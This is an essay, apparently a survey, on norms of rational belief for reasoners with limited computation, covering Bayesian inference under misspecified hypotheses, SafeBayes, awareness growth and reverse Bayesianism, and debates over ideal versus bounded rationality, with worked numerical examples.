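The test uses the person's own credences, so the more overconfident she is, the more easily it excuses her from checking. Suppose someone has, for no reason, a credence of 0.99 that the digit is 7. She expects £9.90 from guessing, so computing the digit is worth only 10 pence to her, and if it costs more, the test allows her to skip it. Someone who is certain of the wrong digit expects to gain nothing from checking.

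People can also reason badly and become certain of something false. In *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, Staffel and De Bona (2023) describe Bob, who wants to hang a swing from a tree. He makes an avoidable mistake in calculating whether the tree is strong enough and concludes that it is. Under Pettigrew's framework, Bob should update on this result and hang the swing. But Pettigrew's arguments for updating cover only the worlds that the person still regards as possible afterwards, which in Bob's case exclude the actual one. Staffel and De Bona prove a stronger result that covers the other worlds too. As long as Bob's new credences fit his new certainty, any departure from superconditionalization exposes him to a sure loss, even if that certainty is misplaced.

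One response is to accept the verdict. Few people would blame Bob for relying on a tree expert who mistakenly told him that the tree belonged to a strong species, and perhaps he is no more to blame for relying on his own arithmetic. Another response is to add separate norms for how people should become certain of things. The second seems better, because Bob was able to do the calculation and his children's safety was a good reason to check it. Ordinary Bayesianism also needs such norms, because it has no rule against becoming certain of something by a lucky guess and then conditionalizing on it.

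Even with norms for inputs and a duty to think when thinking is worth the effort, the person who is 99 per cent confident of a 7 has still broken no rule. She knows that exactly one of the ten digits is correct, so her credences in them must sum to 1, and they do. Subjective Bayesians are just as permissive about people's starting credences in empirical claims, but they can expect evidence to correct bad ones. Here the obvious evidence would be the digits of pi already computed. If about a tenth of the first million are 7s, that seems a good reason for a credence near 0.1 that the next uncomputed digit is a 7, but none of these norms requires her to treat it as one. A norm that ruled out 0.99 would have to specify how computed answers bear on uncomputed ones.

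## When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The person who is 99 per cent confident of a 7 still gives some credence to the right digit, so she can correct herself by computing it. A reasoner whose hypotheses are all false cannot correct herself this way. Statisticians call this misspecification. The assumption that the true process is in the hypothesis space is called realizability, and when it holds, game theorists say that a player's prior has a "grain of truth". If the hypotheses form a continuum, such as all the possible biases of a coin, each one may have zero credence. The assumption is then that the prior gives some credence to every range of hypotheses around the truth, however narrow.

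The Dutch book and accuracy arguments do not depend on realizability, because they are about whether credences are coherent. The bound on total log loss does not depend on it either, but the theorems showing that credences approach the truth generally do.

### Two wrong coins

Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a coin: that it lands heads with probability 2/3, and that it lands heads with probability 1/3. It gives each a credence of 1/2. The coin is in fact fair. A head is twice as probable on the first hypothesis as on the second, so every head doubles the odds on the first and every tail halves them. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, the odds are

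$$\frac{Cr(2/3 \mid \text{flips})}{Cr(1/3 \mid \text{flips})} = \frac{(2/3)^H (1/3)^T}{(1/3)^H (2/3)^T} = 2^{H-T}.$$

With a fair coin, $H - T$ is zero on average, but its standard deviation after $n$ flips is $\sqrt{n}$. After 10,000 flips, one side typically leads by around 100, which gives odds of around $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, to 1. Although the two hypotheses are equally wrong, the odds favour one of them by at least 1,000 to 1 in more than nine cases out of ten.

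The favourite also keeps changing, though less and less often. The lead goes up or down by one with each flip, and such a random walk returns to zero infinitely often. On average the favourite changes about 40 times in the first 10,000 flips and about 400 times in the first million. Between changes, the reasoner is nearly certain of one false hypothesis or the other. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse the same example with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They mention Ziheng Yang's conjecture that this effect explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

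The reasoner does not expect any of this. Under either of its hypotheses, one side soon takes a permanent lead, so the reasoner's prior gives probability 0 to the favourite changing infinitely often.

Its predictions suffer as well. Suppose the 10,000 flips contain 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails. The total log losses are then:

| Predictor | Total log loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 10,000 |
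| Always 2/3 for heads | about 10,800 |
| Always 1/3 for heads | about 10,900 |
| The Bayesian reasoner | at most about 10,801 |

The reasoner does nearly as well as its better hypothesis, as the log-loss bound guarantees. But it would have done better if it had learned nothing, because its first prediction, the average of 2/3 and 1/3, was exactly right, and updating on the evidence moved it away from that value.

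Adding the true hypothesis solves the problem quickly. If the reasoner had also given the fair-coin hypothesis a credence of one in a million, it would usually have become the most probable hypothesis within about 500 flips.

### The closest false hypothesis

The two coins are an unusual case because neither is better than the other. To say when one false hypothesis is better, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ gives the true probabilities and $q$ those of a hypothesis, the divergence is

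$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with $q$ instead of $p$. It is zero only if the two agree. For a fair coin, both of the reasoner's hypotheses have a divergence of about 0.085 bits, so over 10,000 flips each accumulates roughly 850 bits more log loss than the truth, with some variation due to chance.

If one hypothesis has a smaller divergence than the others, its advantage in log loss grows in proportion to the number of observations, while chance fluctuations grow only like the square root of that number. Its posterior odds therefore tend to grow exponentially. Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses, which in simple cases are those with the smallest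 divergence. If the set contains only one hypothesis, the reasoner settles on it, but if it contains several, as with the two coins, the posterior need not converge.

The posterior can also take longer to settle on the closest hypothesis than it would if that hypothesis were true. If the coin's real bias is 0.6, the posterior eventually settles on 2/3, which is closer than 1/3. But after 50 flips there is about a 6 per cent chance that tails are ahead and the posterior therefore favours 1/3, compared with about half of one per cent if the bias were 2/3.

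An infinite set of hypotheses may include so many inferior ones that some fit the data better by luck than the one closest to the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the posterior still concentrates near the closest hypothesis if the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near it and the hypothesis space is not too complex, in a sense the paper defines. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the condition on the prior is not enough by itself.

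The closest hypothesis may still be useful. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that in regression, which estimates how one quantity depends on others, a reasoner who wrongly assumes that the errors in the data follow a bell curve can still learn the right relationship.

Matters are more complicated for a reasoner whose actions affect what it observes. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves that the posterior then concentrates on hypotheses that are nearly the closest given how often the learner has taken each action. Changing the actions can change which hypothesis is closest. Suppose a fisherman has two theories about his chance of a catch on any given day:

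| | North lake | South lake |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 60% | 80% |
| Theory B | 80% | 60% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

If he believes A, he goes to the south lake, where B is closer to the truth. Once he comes to believe B, he goes to the north lake, where A is closer. So if he always goes where a catch seems more likely, he will go back and forth forever, expecting a catch on at least 70 per cent of days but getting one on 50 per cent.

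### When the average is not like any hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen found that Bayesian regression can go badly wrong even when the closest hypothesis is a good one. In their simplest experiment, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it draws $X$ at random between −1 and 1 and sets $Y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, it sets both $X$ and $Y$ to zero. In each hypothesis, $Y$ is a polynomial in $X$ of degree at most 50, plus noise with the same spread everywhere. All the hypotheses are false because half the points have no noise, but the closest one, the flat line $Y = 0$, correctly gives the average of $Y$ at every $X$.

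The points at zero lie exactly on the right line, yet after 100 observations the Bayesian estimate was a curve that wiggled around it. In a larger experiment with 50 possible inputs, only four of which mattered, the Bayesian reasoner's squared error was on average about three times that of the best hypothesis over the first 100 observations. It also overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer with 100 possible inputs than with 50. When the data fitted the assumption of equal noise, Bayesian inference did very well in both cases. Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that, in a more artificial problem with infinitely many hypotheses, the posterior can stay concentrated on bad ones forever.

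The log-loss bound applies here too, yet the reasoner's squared error is large. For any single hypothesis in this problem, a log loss close to the best implies a squared error close to the best. This does not hold for the reasoner, because a Bayesian predicts with an average over hypotheses, and the average need not resemble any of them. Here the reasoner averages over complicated curves that all pass close to the points at zero, so it is very confident about $Y$ when $X$ is zero, and is right each time. This lowers its total log loss by more than its bad predictions elsewhere raise it. For the first 100 or so observations, its total log loss was even lower than that of the best single hypothesis, while its squared error was much worse.

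This cannot happen if a hypothesis space contains every average of its members. The two coins don't meet this condition because their average, a fair coin, is missing. Grünwald and van Ommen note that in ordinary regression, a space would have to be hopelessly large to meet it.

Their remedy is to learn more slowly, by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$Cr_\eta(h \mid \text{data}) \propto Cr(h)\; Cr(\text{data} \mid h)^{\eta}.$$

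Setting $\eta = 1$ gives ordinary conditionalization, and with $\eta = 0$ the reasoner never learns anything. For the two coins, the odds become $2^{\eta(H-T)}$, so with $\eta = 0.01$ a lead of 100 heads gives odds of only 2 to 1.

The difficulty is choosing $\eta$. Inferring it by Bayesian methods, as another unknown, does not work because those methods favor low log loss, which the reasoner already has. Grünwald's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates, at each step, the expected loss from predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the value with the smallest total loss. This prevents a value from scoring well because of an average that is unlike any of the hypotheses. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose a value of about 0.4 and recovered the flat line well.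 In the larger experiments, it did far better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the hypotheses were false, and only slightly worse when one was true.

SafeBayes does not solve misspecification in general. Nothing in the two-coin problem systematically makes it learn more slowly, because either coin does equally badly when used alone. Grünwald and van Ommen call their test case "evilly chosen" and leave open how often similar failures occur with real data. They also say that anyone who cares only about log loss should use ordinary Bayesian inference. How fast a reasoner should learn therefore depends on what it will use its beliefs for, which is awkward for a theory that separates belief from purpose.

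### Hypotheses as experts

One defence of Bayesian reasoning is that it does not need a true hypothesis. MIRI describes the hypotheses as experts and the posterior as a measure of how much the reasoner trusts each one. An expert who predicts better than the reasoner gains trust, and the log-loss bound limits how far the reasoner can fall behind any expert. This is a good defence of the Bayesian as a forecaster, if log loss is the right measure and at least one expert is good. But MIRI also lists several things that this defence does not guarantee.

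A forecaster is calibrated if things it calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. The reasoner with two coins is not calibrated, because it usually gives one side a probability close to 2/3, and that side comes up only half the time.

Estimates of averages can be much further off. Suppose an insurance policy has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a claim of £10 million, so the average cost is £1,000. A hypothesis that puts the chance at one in a million predicts an average of £10, which is too low by a factor of 100. But its extra log loss is only about 0.0005 bits per policy, because claims are so rare. If the other hypotheses have higher log loss, the reasoner will settle on this one.

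Good predictions also do not guarantee correct beliefs about what lies behind the data. Suppose the incomes in a town follow a single lopsided distribution, and a reasoner considers only hypotheses that divide the population into one or more groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution. Several bell curves together fit a lopsided shape better than one does. With enough data, the reasoner will predict incomes well but will be wrongly confident that the town contains several distinct groups.

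The same problem arises with causes. Someone who has never heard of air pressure might consider only the hypotheses that a falling barometer causes storms and that barometers and storms are unrelated. The first predicts storms much better, so it ends up with most of the probability. This does no harm until the person tries to prevent a storm by holding the needle still. No past observation involved holding the needle, so the log-loss bound gives no protection. Choosing good actions therefore requires a further guarantee. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to provide one by allowing hypotheses that are sets of probability distributions.

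### Small worlds and the catch-all

The reasoner with two coins has plenty of evidence that something is wrong. Under either hypothesis, 10,000 flips should give one side a lead of about 3,300, and a lead of 100 is more than 30 standard deviations from that. But Bayes' theorem compares each hypothesis only with the others on the list, so if the data are very improbable under all of them, the improbability cancels out.

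A reasoner can check separately whether the data are the kind its prior led it to expect. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression data fail this check. After about 90 observations, the reasoner's log loss was so far below that of the best hypothesis that its own prior gave a gap that large a probability below $e^{-30}$. This check shows that the list of hypotheses is inadequate but does not provide a better one.

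Leonard Savage recognized in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that nobody can work with a complete list of possibilities. Under his theory, a person would in principle consider every way the world might be and then choose one plan for their whole life. He thought it impossible to plan even a picnic this way. In practice, people use what he called small worlds, which ignore most distinctions. Someone packing for a picnic might distinguish only "rain" from "no rain", each of which covers a huge number of more detailed possibilities. A small world is satisfactory if it leads to the same choice as the full world would. Savage could not find a usable test for this, and applying the definition directly would mean working out the choice in the full world.

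Unlike "rain" and "no rain", a list of scientific theories usually doesn't cover every possibility. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, that none of the listed theories is true. This makes the list complete, but using Bayes' theorem then requires a likelihood for the catch-all, which is the probability of the evidence if the truth is something nobody has thought of. It is hard to see where this number could come from.

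The number can matter a great deal. Suppose a doctor gives a credence of 0.45 to an infection, 0.45 to an allergy and 0.1 to anything else. A blood test then gives a result that has a probability of 0.02 with the infection and 0.005 with the allergy. Her posterior depends on how probable the result is if the cause is something else:

| Probability of the result given "something else" | Infection | Allergy | Something else |
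|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

In every row the infection is four times as probable as the allergy, which is why some philosophers would leave out the catch-all and compare only the named theories. Shimony suggested that each investigation should calculate probabilities within its own "local" universe of discourse. The doctor can then say that the infection has a probability of 0.8 *if* the cause is one of the two she has considered. She can say this honestly, but it does not help her decide whether to order more tests.

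De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that philosophers have been wrong to reject the catch-all. Her example is someone who has never heard of short stories, receives a wrapped book, and thinks it must be a novel or a collection of poems. On the orthodox view, this person's credences cover "neither a novel nor poems" from the start. When the person hears of short stories, they learn to draw a distinction within an old region of possibilities rather than gaining a new one.

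Steele and Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that "everything else" makes sense only relative to some complete set of possibilities, which the person has no access to. They accept that people can have credences in vague claims, including some catch-alls, but deny that rationality obviously requires it. De Canson's view on this point seems reasonable, at least for subjective Bayesians, who already let people choose priors without a principled basis. But having a credence in the catch-all doesn't settle how to divide that credence when a new theory arrives.

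### Keeping the old ratios

Philosophers and economists call the arrival of a new possibility awareness growth. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it, reverse Bayesianism. If $A$ and $B$ are incompatible claims that a person already had some credence in, the ratio between them should stay the same:

$$\frac{Cr_{\text{new}}(A)}{Cr_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{Cr_{\text{old}}(A)}{Cr_{\text{old}}(B)}.$$

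Like conditionalization, the rule keeps the ratios between credences in the possibilities that remain. If the recipient of the book had credences of 0.8 in a novel and 0.2 in poems, and now gives 0.1 to short stories, the others become 0.72 and 0.18. As Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, the rule does not fully determine the new credences. In this case, it does not determine the 0.1 for short stories. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, generalized the theory to cover discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

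Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, raised a problem with two examples. In the first, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and have a credence of 0.5 that it is Bob and 0.5 that it is the landlord. It then occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten pence coin, and you think that the tails side always shows a lion. You then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Reasonable credences might change as follows:

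| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant | – | 0.2 |
| | | |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tails with Stonehenge | – | 0.1 |

At first, "a tenant is singing" had the same credence as "Bob is singing", and "tails" had the same credence as "lion". If every ratio had to stay the same, the new possibility would get a credence of 0 in both examples, so some ratio has to change. In the flat, the landlord and Bob should stay equal, and a tenant should become more likely than the landlord. With the coin, heads and tails should stay equal, and a lion should become less likely than heads. The two examples have exactly the same form, so no rule based only on the form and the old credences can get both right.

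The difference seems to lie in the reasons for the credences. You gave heads 0.5 because the coin is fair, which has nothing to do with what is engraved on it, but you gave the landlord 0.5 because you thought the singer was one of two people. Mahtani's own diagnosis is that people have attitudes to possibilities that have never crossed their minds. If you learned that there was another tenant, you would be mildly surprised on a first visit to a large shared house, but astonished if you had often stayed in Bob's small flat. She thinks that only an earlier, unconscious attitude could explain the difference in surprise.

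One reply divides the change into two steps. The person first gives the new possibility a credence of 0, which keeps all the ratios, and then updates. But conditionalization can never raise a credence from 0, so the second step would need a different rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead proposes that the person first revises the set of possibilities and only then extends their credences to it. He argues that Mahtani's examples show we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

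Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples are more direct. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, a possibility you had not considered. You now think an affair less likely relative to their just being good friends, although you had already considered both. Similarly, special relativity changed physicists' relative confidence in claims they had already considered about the speed of light.

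The problem also arises when someone only draws a finer distinction. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. You realize that its language could be easy or difficult, and that the cinema's owner, who has simple tastes, would choose a film with easy language. Since you associate easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely than before.

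A defender of the rule could say that you should have expected a thriller all along, and that you have only corrected careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have made the inference without the idea of language difficulty. Another defence is that "they are having an affair" means something different once you know about the party, so the rule does not apply. But the rule never applies if every new idea changes what all the old claims mean.

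Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, under which the old credences must stay the same only on the supposition that one of the old possibilities is true. The film example counts against this too. Every film that is easy or difficult to follow is still a thriller or a comedy, so the supposition excludes nothing and the credences would still have to stay the same. They leave the question open for discoveries that add new possibilities instead of dividing old ones. The original rule remains plausible where the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison between the old ones, but deciding whether it does takes judgement.

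Even where the old ratios should stay the same, they may hardly matter. Suppose the reasoner with two coins thinks of the fair coin only after the 10,000 flips. It can keep its odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 between the old hypotheses and still calculate how well the fair coin would have predicted the data. If it treats the fair coin as having had a prior of one in a million, the odds against the old favourite are now about $2^{780}$ to 1.

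The reasoner has to be careful about that imagined prior. A hypothesis that lists the 10,000 results fits them perfectly, and if it had the same prior as the fair coin, its posterior would be $2^{10{,}000}$ times as high. Weighting hypotheses by program length would give the list a suitably tiny prior. But a reasoner that thinks of its hypotheses after seeing the data has to work out what credence each one deserved beforehand, and none of the rules for awareness growth provides a way to do this.

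## What a norm for a limited reasoner must provide

Reasoners with limited time and memory are often advised to use rules of thumb, settle for the first answer that is good enough, or run a program that approximates the Bayesian answer. When philosophers and computer scientists say that such reasoners still lack a normative theory, they mean that nobody has given them what Bayesianism gives an outside observer with unlimited time: an exact standard for belief, and an argument that anyone who departs from it does worse by their own lights.

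### The demand for foundations

In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant explicitly ask for a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations about as strong as those Bayesianism provides for agents outside it. They don't require that anyone be able to run it. They compare themselves to a theorist whose abstract model a programmer dismisses as too slow to use. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that usable programs also do.

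They therefore object to more than the fact that nobody can run AIXI, the agent that maximizes expected reward under a Solomonoff prior. AIXI helps explain a small agent to the extent that the agent approximately updates over a nearly good enough hypothesis space. But an agent inside the world also has problems that AIXI does not have, such as how far to trust its own later conclusions, and approximately solving AIXI's problem does not solve these.

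Sometimes there is no exact answer to approximate. Suppose a night watchman knows that he will stay awake if and only if his credence that he will stay awake is below 0.5. Any credence below 0.5 is too low, because he will then stay awake, and any credence of 0.5 or above is too high, because he will then fall asleep. Every credence he could have is wrong by at least 0.5, and unlimited computing power would not change that.

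Another way to set a standard is to imagine a designer who thinks about the world from outside and chooses which agent to put into it. Laurent Orseau defined the intelligence of embedded agents this way. Demski and Garrabrant object that a real agent cannot step outside the universe to work out how to think.

### Ideals that apply to everyone

Defenders of ideal norms reply that these norms already apply to limited reasoners, who simply fail to meet them. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, compares the norms of rationality to the rules of a library. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. Given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because they use the same ranking of possibilities and differ only in what they treat as fixed. Likewise, people ought never to forget evidence, but if they have forgotten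 some, they ought to respect what they remember.

Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that rationality requires logical omniscience, because logical facts, not the believer's reasoning, justify beliefs about logic. This seems to give the wrong result for two students who meet an unfamiliar logical truth, one of whom gives it a credence of 0.5 while the other jumps to 1. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, reports Julia Staffel's solution, which is that 1 is the rational credence but the second student does not hold it rationally, while the first student rationally holds a credence that is not the rational one. Jackson objects that this could make it rational for people to have credences they could never reach, even with unlimited time to think.

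In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) argues that imperfect reasoners have reason to care about ideal rationality because they benefit from getting closer to it. Less incoherent credences tend to be more accurate and to lose less money to Dutch books. Staffel compares this to partly learning a language, which is still useful, unlike coming second for a dream job.

Whether closer is better depends on what "closer" means. Lena has to post odds on a complicated sentence, $T$, and on its negation. $T$ is a logical truth, but she cannot tell. She considered the two on different days and has a credence of 0.9 in $T$ and 0.5 in not-$T$. When she notices that these sum to 1.4, she could lower the first to 0.5 or take 0.2 off each. The table shows the results if a bookmaker trades at most one ticket on each sentence:

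| Credences in $T$ and not-$T$ | Squared error | Sure loss to a bookmaker who cannot tell whether $T$ is true | Loss to a bookmaker who has proved $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.60 |

If Lena lowers only her credence in $T$, she breaks one fewer rule, but her error nearly doubles and she can lose more to a bookmaker who knows the proof. The number of broken rules is therefore a poor measure of rationality. Lowering each credence by 0.2 is the smallest change that makes the sum 1, and it improves her accuracy whether $T$ is true or false. Staffel's results concern improvements like this one, so the case does not refute her.

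The size of the possible sure loss is not a good measure either, since it is zero in both of the last two rows. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that credences are useful because they recommend good actions, and that a Dutch book score does not measure this well. He replaces that score with a scoring rule like those used for accuracy. If the practical and epistemic scores are similar enough, some small move towards coherence is still sure to improve both.

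A further difficulty is that how incoherent a reasoner becomes after updating can depend on what she happens to learn. Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.5 that a pipe is cracked. She thinks a gauge will drop with probability 0.15 if the pipe is cracked and 0.05 if it is not. These numbers imply a probability of 0.10 that the gauge will drop, but she guesses 0.08 without doing the sum. She then updates by Bayes' theorem, dividing by her own credence in what she sees. If the gauge stays still, her new credences in "crack" and "no crack" are 0.46 and 0.52, which is nearly coherent. If it drops, they are 0.94 and 0.31, which sum to 1.25. Her reasoning is the same in both cases. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that comparisons between incoherent reasoners therefore depend too much on luck.

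She could have avoided this by dividing by 0.10. Versions of Bayes' rule that give the same result for coherent credences can give different results for incoherent ones, so she needs another principle to choose between them. Staffel (2021), in *Updating incoherent credences*, proposes avoiding any updating plan that increases the sure loss a bookmaker could impose.

Closeness to coherence has some value, but it is hard to use as a guide. With hundreds of related claims, finding the nearest coherent credences may take more computation than the reasoner can do. Jackson says Staffel intends her theory to evaluate reasoners, not to advise them, and finds this disappointing in an account of rationality for imperfect thinkers.

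### Norms that fit the reasoner

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad thinks limits on the mind matter in the same way as limits on the body, which are why nobody is obliged to lift a five-ton boulder by hand. He also focuses on the processes that produce beliefs rather than on the beliefs themselves. Suppose the evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that a distant tree is a pine and 30 per cent likely that it is a birch. People asked many such questions tend to answer "pine" about 70 per cent of the time, so they are right 58 per cent of the time. They would be right 70 per cent of the time if they always answered "pine". They may be drawing a single sample from memory instead of surveying everything they know. Thorstad thinks this can be a rational way to answer if drawing more samples would take too long.

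Some people who study limited reasoners do not reject ideal theories. In *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, Karlan praises the restraint of Robin McKenna's *Non-Ideal Epistemology* (2023), which treats ideal and non-ideal epistemology as compatible because they often have different subjects. Karlan himself sketches a more combative position.

Carr's main objection is that norms for limited reasoners depend on convention. She uses an example from Dogramaci and others, in which someone infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that a community can check only a small set of inference rules, and that other sets would have served it equally well. She also sees no principled reason to excuse reasoners for a small memory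 but not for a tendency to delusion.

Thorstad answers that a theory can judge people by the accuracy they achieve with the abilities they have, without mentioning a community's rules. He would excuse only the limits of a person's cognitive architecture, the features that stay the same over time and across tasks. He would therefore excuse a limit on working memory, which has a fixed capacity, but not a delusion, which is one of many processes that the same architecture could run. This is a reasonable place to draw the line, although cognitive scientists may disagree about which features are fixed. Another reply to Carr, *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), argues that a result about idealized reasoners is not robust until someone has confirmed that it also holds in other contexts.

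If "ought" implies "can", even a very weak reasoner can count as perfectly rational, which is strange. Suppose a device can only report a credence of 0.5, and each face of a die has a ticket that pays 1 if that face comes up. At that credence, the six tickets together are valued at 3, although exactly one will pay. The device cannot do better, so it has violated no requirement. Thorstad's proposal does not change this, because the defect is part of the device's architecture. It is better to say that the device's credences are bad, even though it is not to blame for them.

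The principle is more plausible as a test of norms than as an excuse for individuals who fail to meet them. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a teacher may set a standard for an A on an exam that most students cannot reach, but that a standard no student could reach would be unreasonable. A norm can therefore apply to reasoners who cannot satisfy it, as Carr says, as long as some physical reasoner could.

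### Seven requirements

These arguments suggest what to look for in the main candidates, which are logical induction, bounded rational inductive agents, infra-Bayesianism, reflective oracles and theories of the cost of thinking. A norm for limited reasoners should meet seven requirements:

1. Some physical reasoner can satisfy it.
2. It forbids something.
3. It gives guidance at finite times.
4. It has a justification comparable to the Dutch book argument.
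5. It does not assume that the truth is among the hypotheses.
6. It covers the reasoner's own thinking and its place in the world.
7. It covers what to think about.

Some physical reasoner must be able to satisfy the norm. Full coherence fails this requirement because no program can compute coherent credences that respect the axioms of arithmetic. A norm can also fail by requiring more effort than it saves. Jackson describes an example from Staffel's book. People often treat a very probable claim as true to make reasoning easier. One proposed rule would then have them recalculate all their other credences on the assumption that the claim is true. Staffel rejects the rule because it would defeat the purpose of simplifying.

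A norm that is easy to satisfy may forbid almost nothing. Christopher Cherniak required only that people sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies in their beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who corrected a few inconsistencies, and only on Tuesdays, would meet this requirement. A good norm should also forbid being 99 per cent confident, for no reason, that an uncomputed digit of pi is a 7.

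A norm should guide a reasoner at finite times, because every physical reasoner eventually stops. Suppose a norm requires only that credences about the binary digits of pi approach 1/2 in the long run. A reasoner could spend its first billion years certain that every uncomputed digit was a 1 and still satisfy the norm.

The need for a justification is clearest with rules of thumb. *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* describes Loeb, who wants to know which of two German cities is larger and stops thinking when the first two dozen facts he recalls all favour Mainz. His rule may have worked well on similar questions, but a good record does not show that anyone who reasons differently is at fault, or that the next question will be similar. Thorstad would reply that rationality is always relative to an environment, but then Loeb needs some way to judge which environment he is in.

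Hacking saw that the Dutch book argument can apply to limited reasoners only if it excludes bookmakers who know more logic than the reasoners do. MIRI suggests counting only bets that depend on quick computations. The argument would be valuable if one simple restriction implied many other features of good reasoning, just as all the probability axioms follow from a single idea in the ordinary version. Otherwise, one might object that the choice of bookmakers already settles what the reasoner ought to know, so the bets add nothing.

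A reasoner cannot follow a norm of settling on the true hypothesis if it has never thought of that hypothesis. For example, the reasoner with only two hypotheses about a coin, both wrong, can only become confident in a falsehood. A norm for such a reasoner needs another definition of success, such as doing nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has. The definition must also suit the reasoner's purposes, since low log loss does not guarantee good actions.

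Conditionalization makes no allowance for the time a reasoner needs to think. It requires new credences as soon as evidence arrives, so a forecaster who needs an hour to process new data gets no usable advice about what to believe during that hour. Abelard Podgorski argues that the acceptable delay depends on how it is rational to deliberate, which a theory of belief at a single moment leaves out. The reasoner's beliefs at different times also have to work together. MIRI notes that Bayesian updating is the main known way to stop an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday. A norm that replaces Bayesian updating needs another way to do this, and it must also handle cases like the watchman's, where holding a belief affects whether it is true.

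Many theories of belief include no guidance on what to think about. In another example from *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Gertrude runs security at a store and has seventeen hours of video of a suspected thief. After one hour she has overwhelming evidence of theft, but she watches the other sixteen. Evidentialism is the view that a belief is rational if the believer's total evidence supports it and she bases it on that evidence. On this view there is nothing wrong with Gertrude's belief, and whether she used her time well is outside the view's scope.

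It is debatable whether this is a matter for epistemology. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad argues that inquiry is not governed by norms specific to knowledge and belief, and should be judged by everything that matters, including time and money. In the exchange that follows Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to the book, Alexandra Peláez objects that someone who wastes time on a conspiracy theory can still investigate it well or badly, for instance by weighing or ignoring counterevidence. Either way, a limited reasoner needs guidance on what to compute, because that choice affects what it will believe.

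### Why no advice fits every problem

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) write in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that no theory can meet the stronger demand for a recipe that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, such as ten hours on a particular computer, whatever the problem.

The strictest version of the demand, that a recipe do as well on every question as the best program for that question, cannot be met. For any yes-or-no question, either the program that immediately prints "yes" or the one that immediately prints "no" is right. The recipe would therefore have to answer every such question correctly, including whether any given program halts, which Turing proved to be impossible.

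A less ambitious recipe would only have to do best on average over some collection of problems. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best average. But which one depends on the collection, since a program that is excellent at chess may be useless for factoring numbers. Someone also has to find that program, and comparing them all would usually take far more than ten hours. If the reasoner does the search itself, that time comes out of its own ten hours.

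General advice about a single question has another problem, which is that the question alone may not justify a credence. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between a payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the $10^{100}$th binary digit of pi. Standard decision theory recommends computing the digit, which is probably not feasible. If no practical method can predict such digits better than chance, taking the 0.6 seems rational. But the grounds for a credence of 1/2 come from the digits already computed and the failure of attempts to predict them, not from the question itself.

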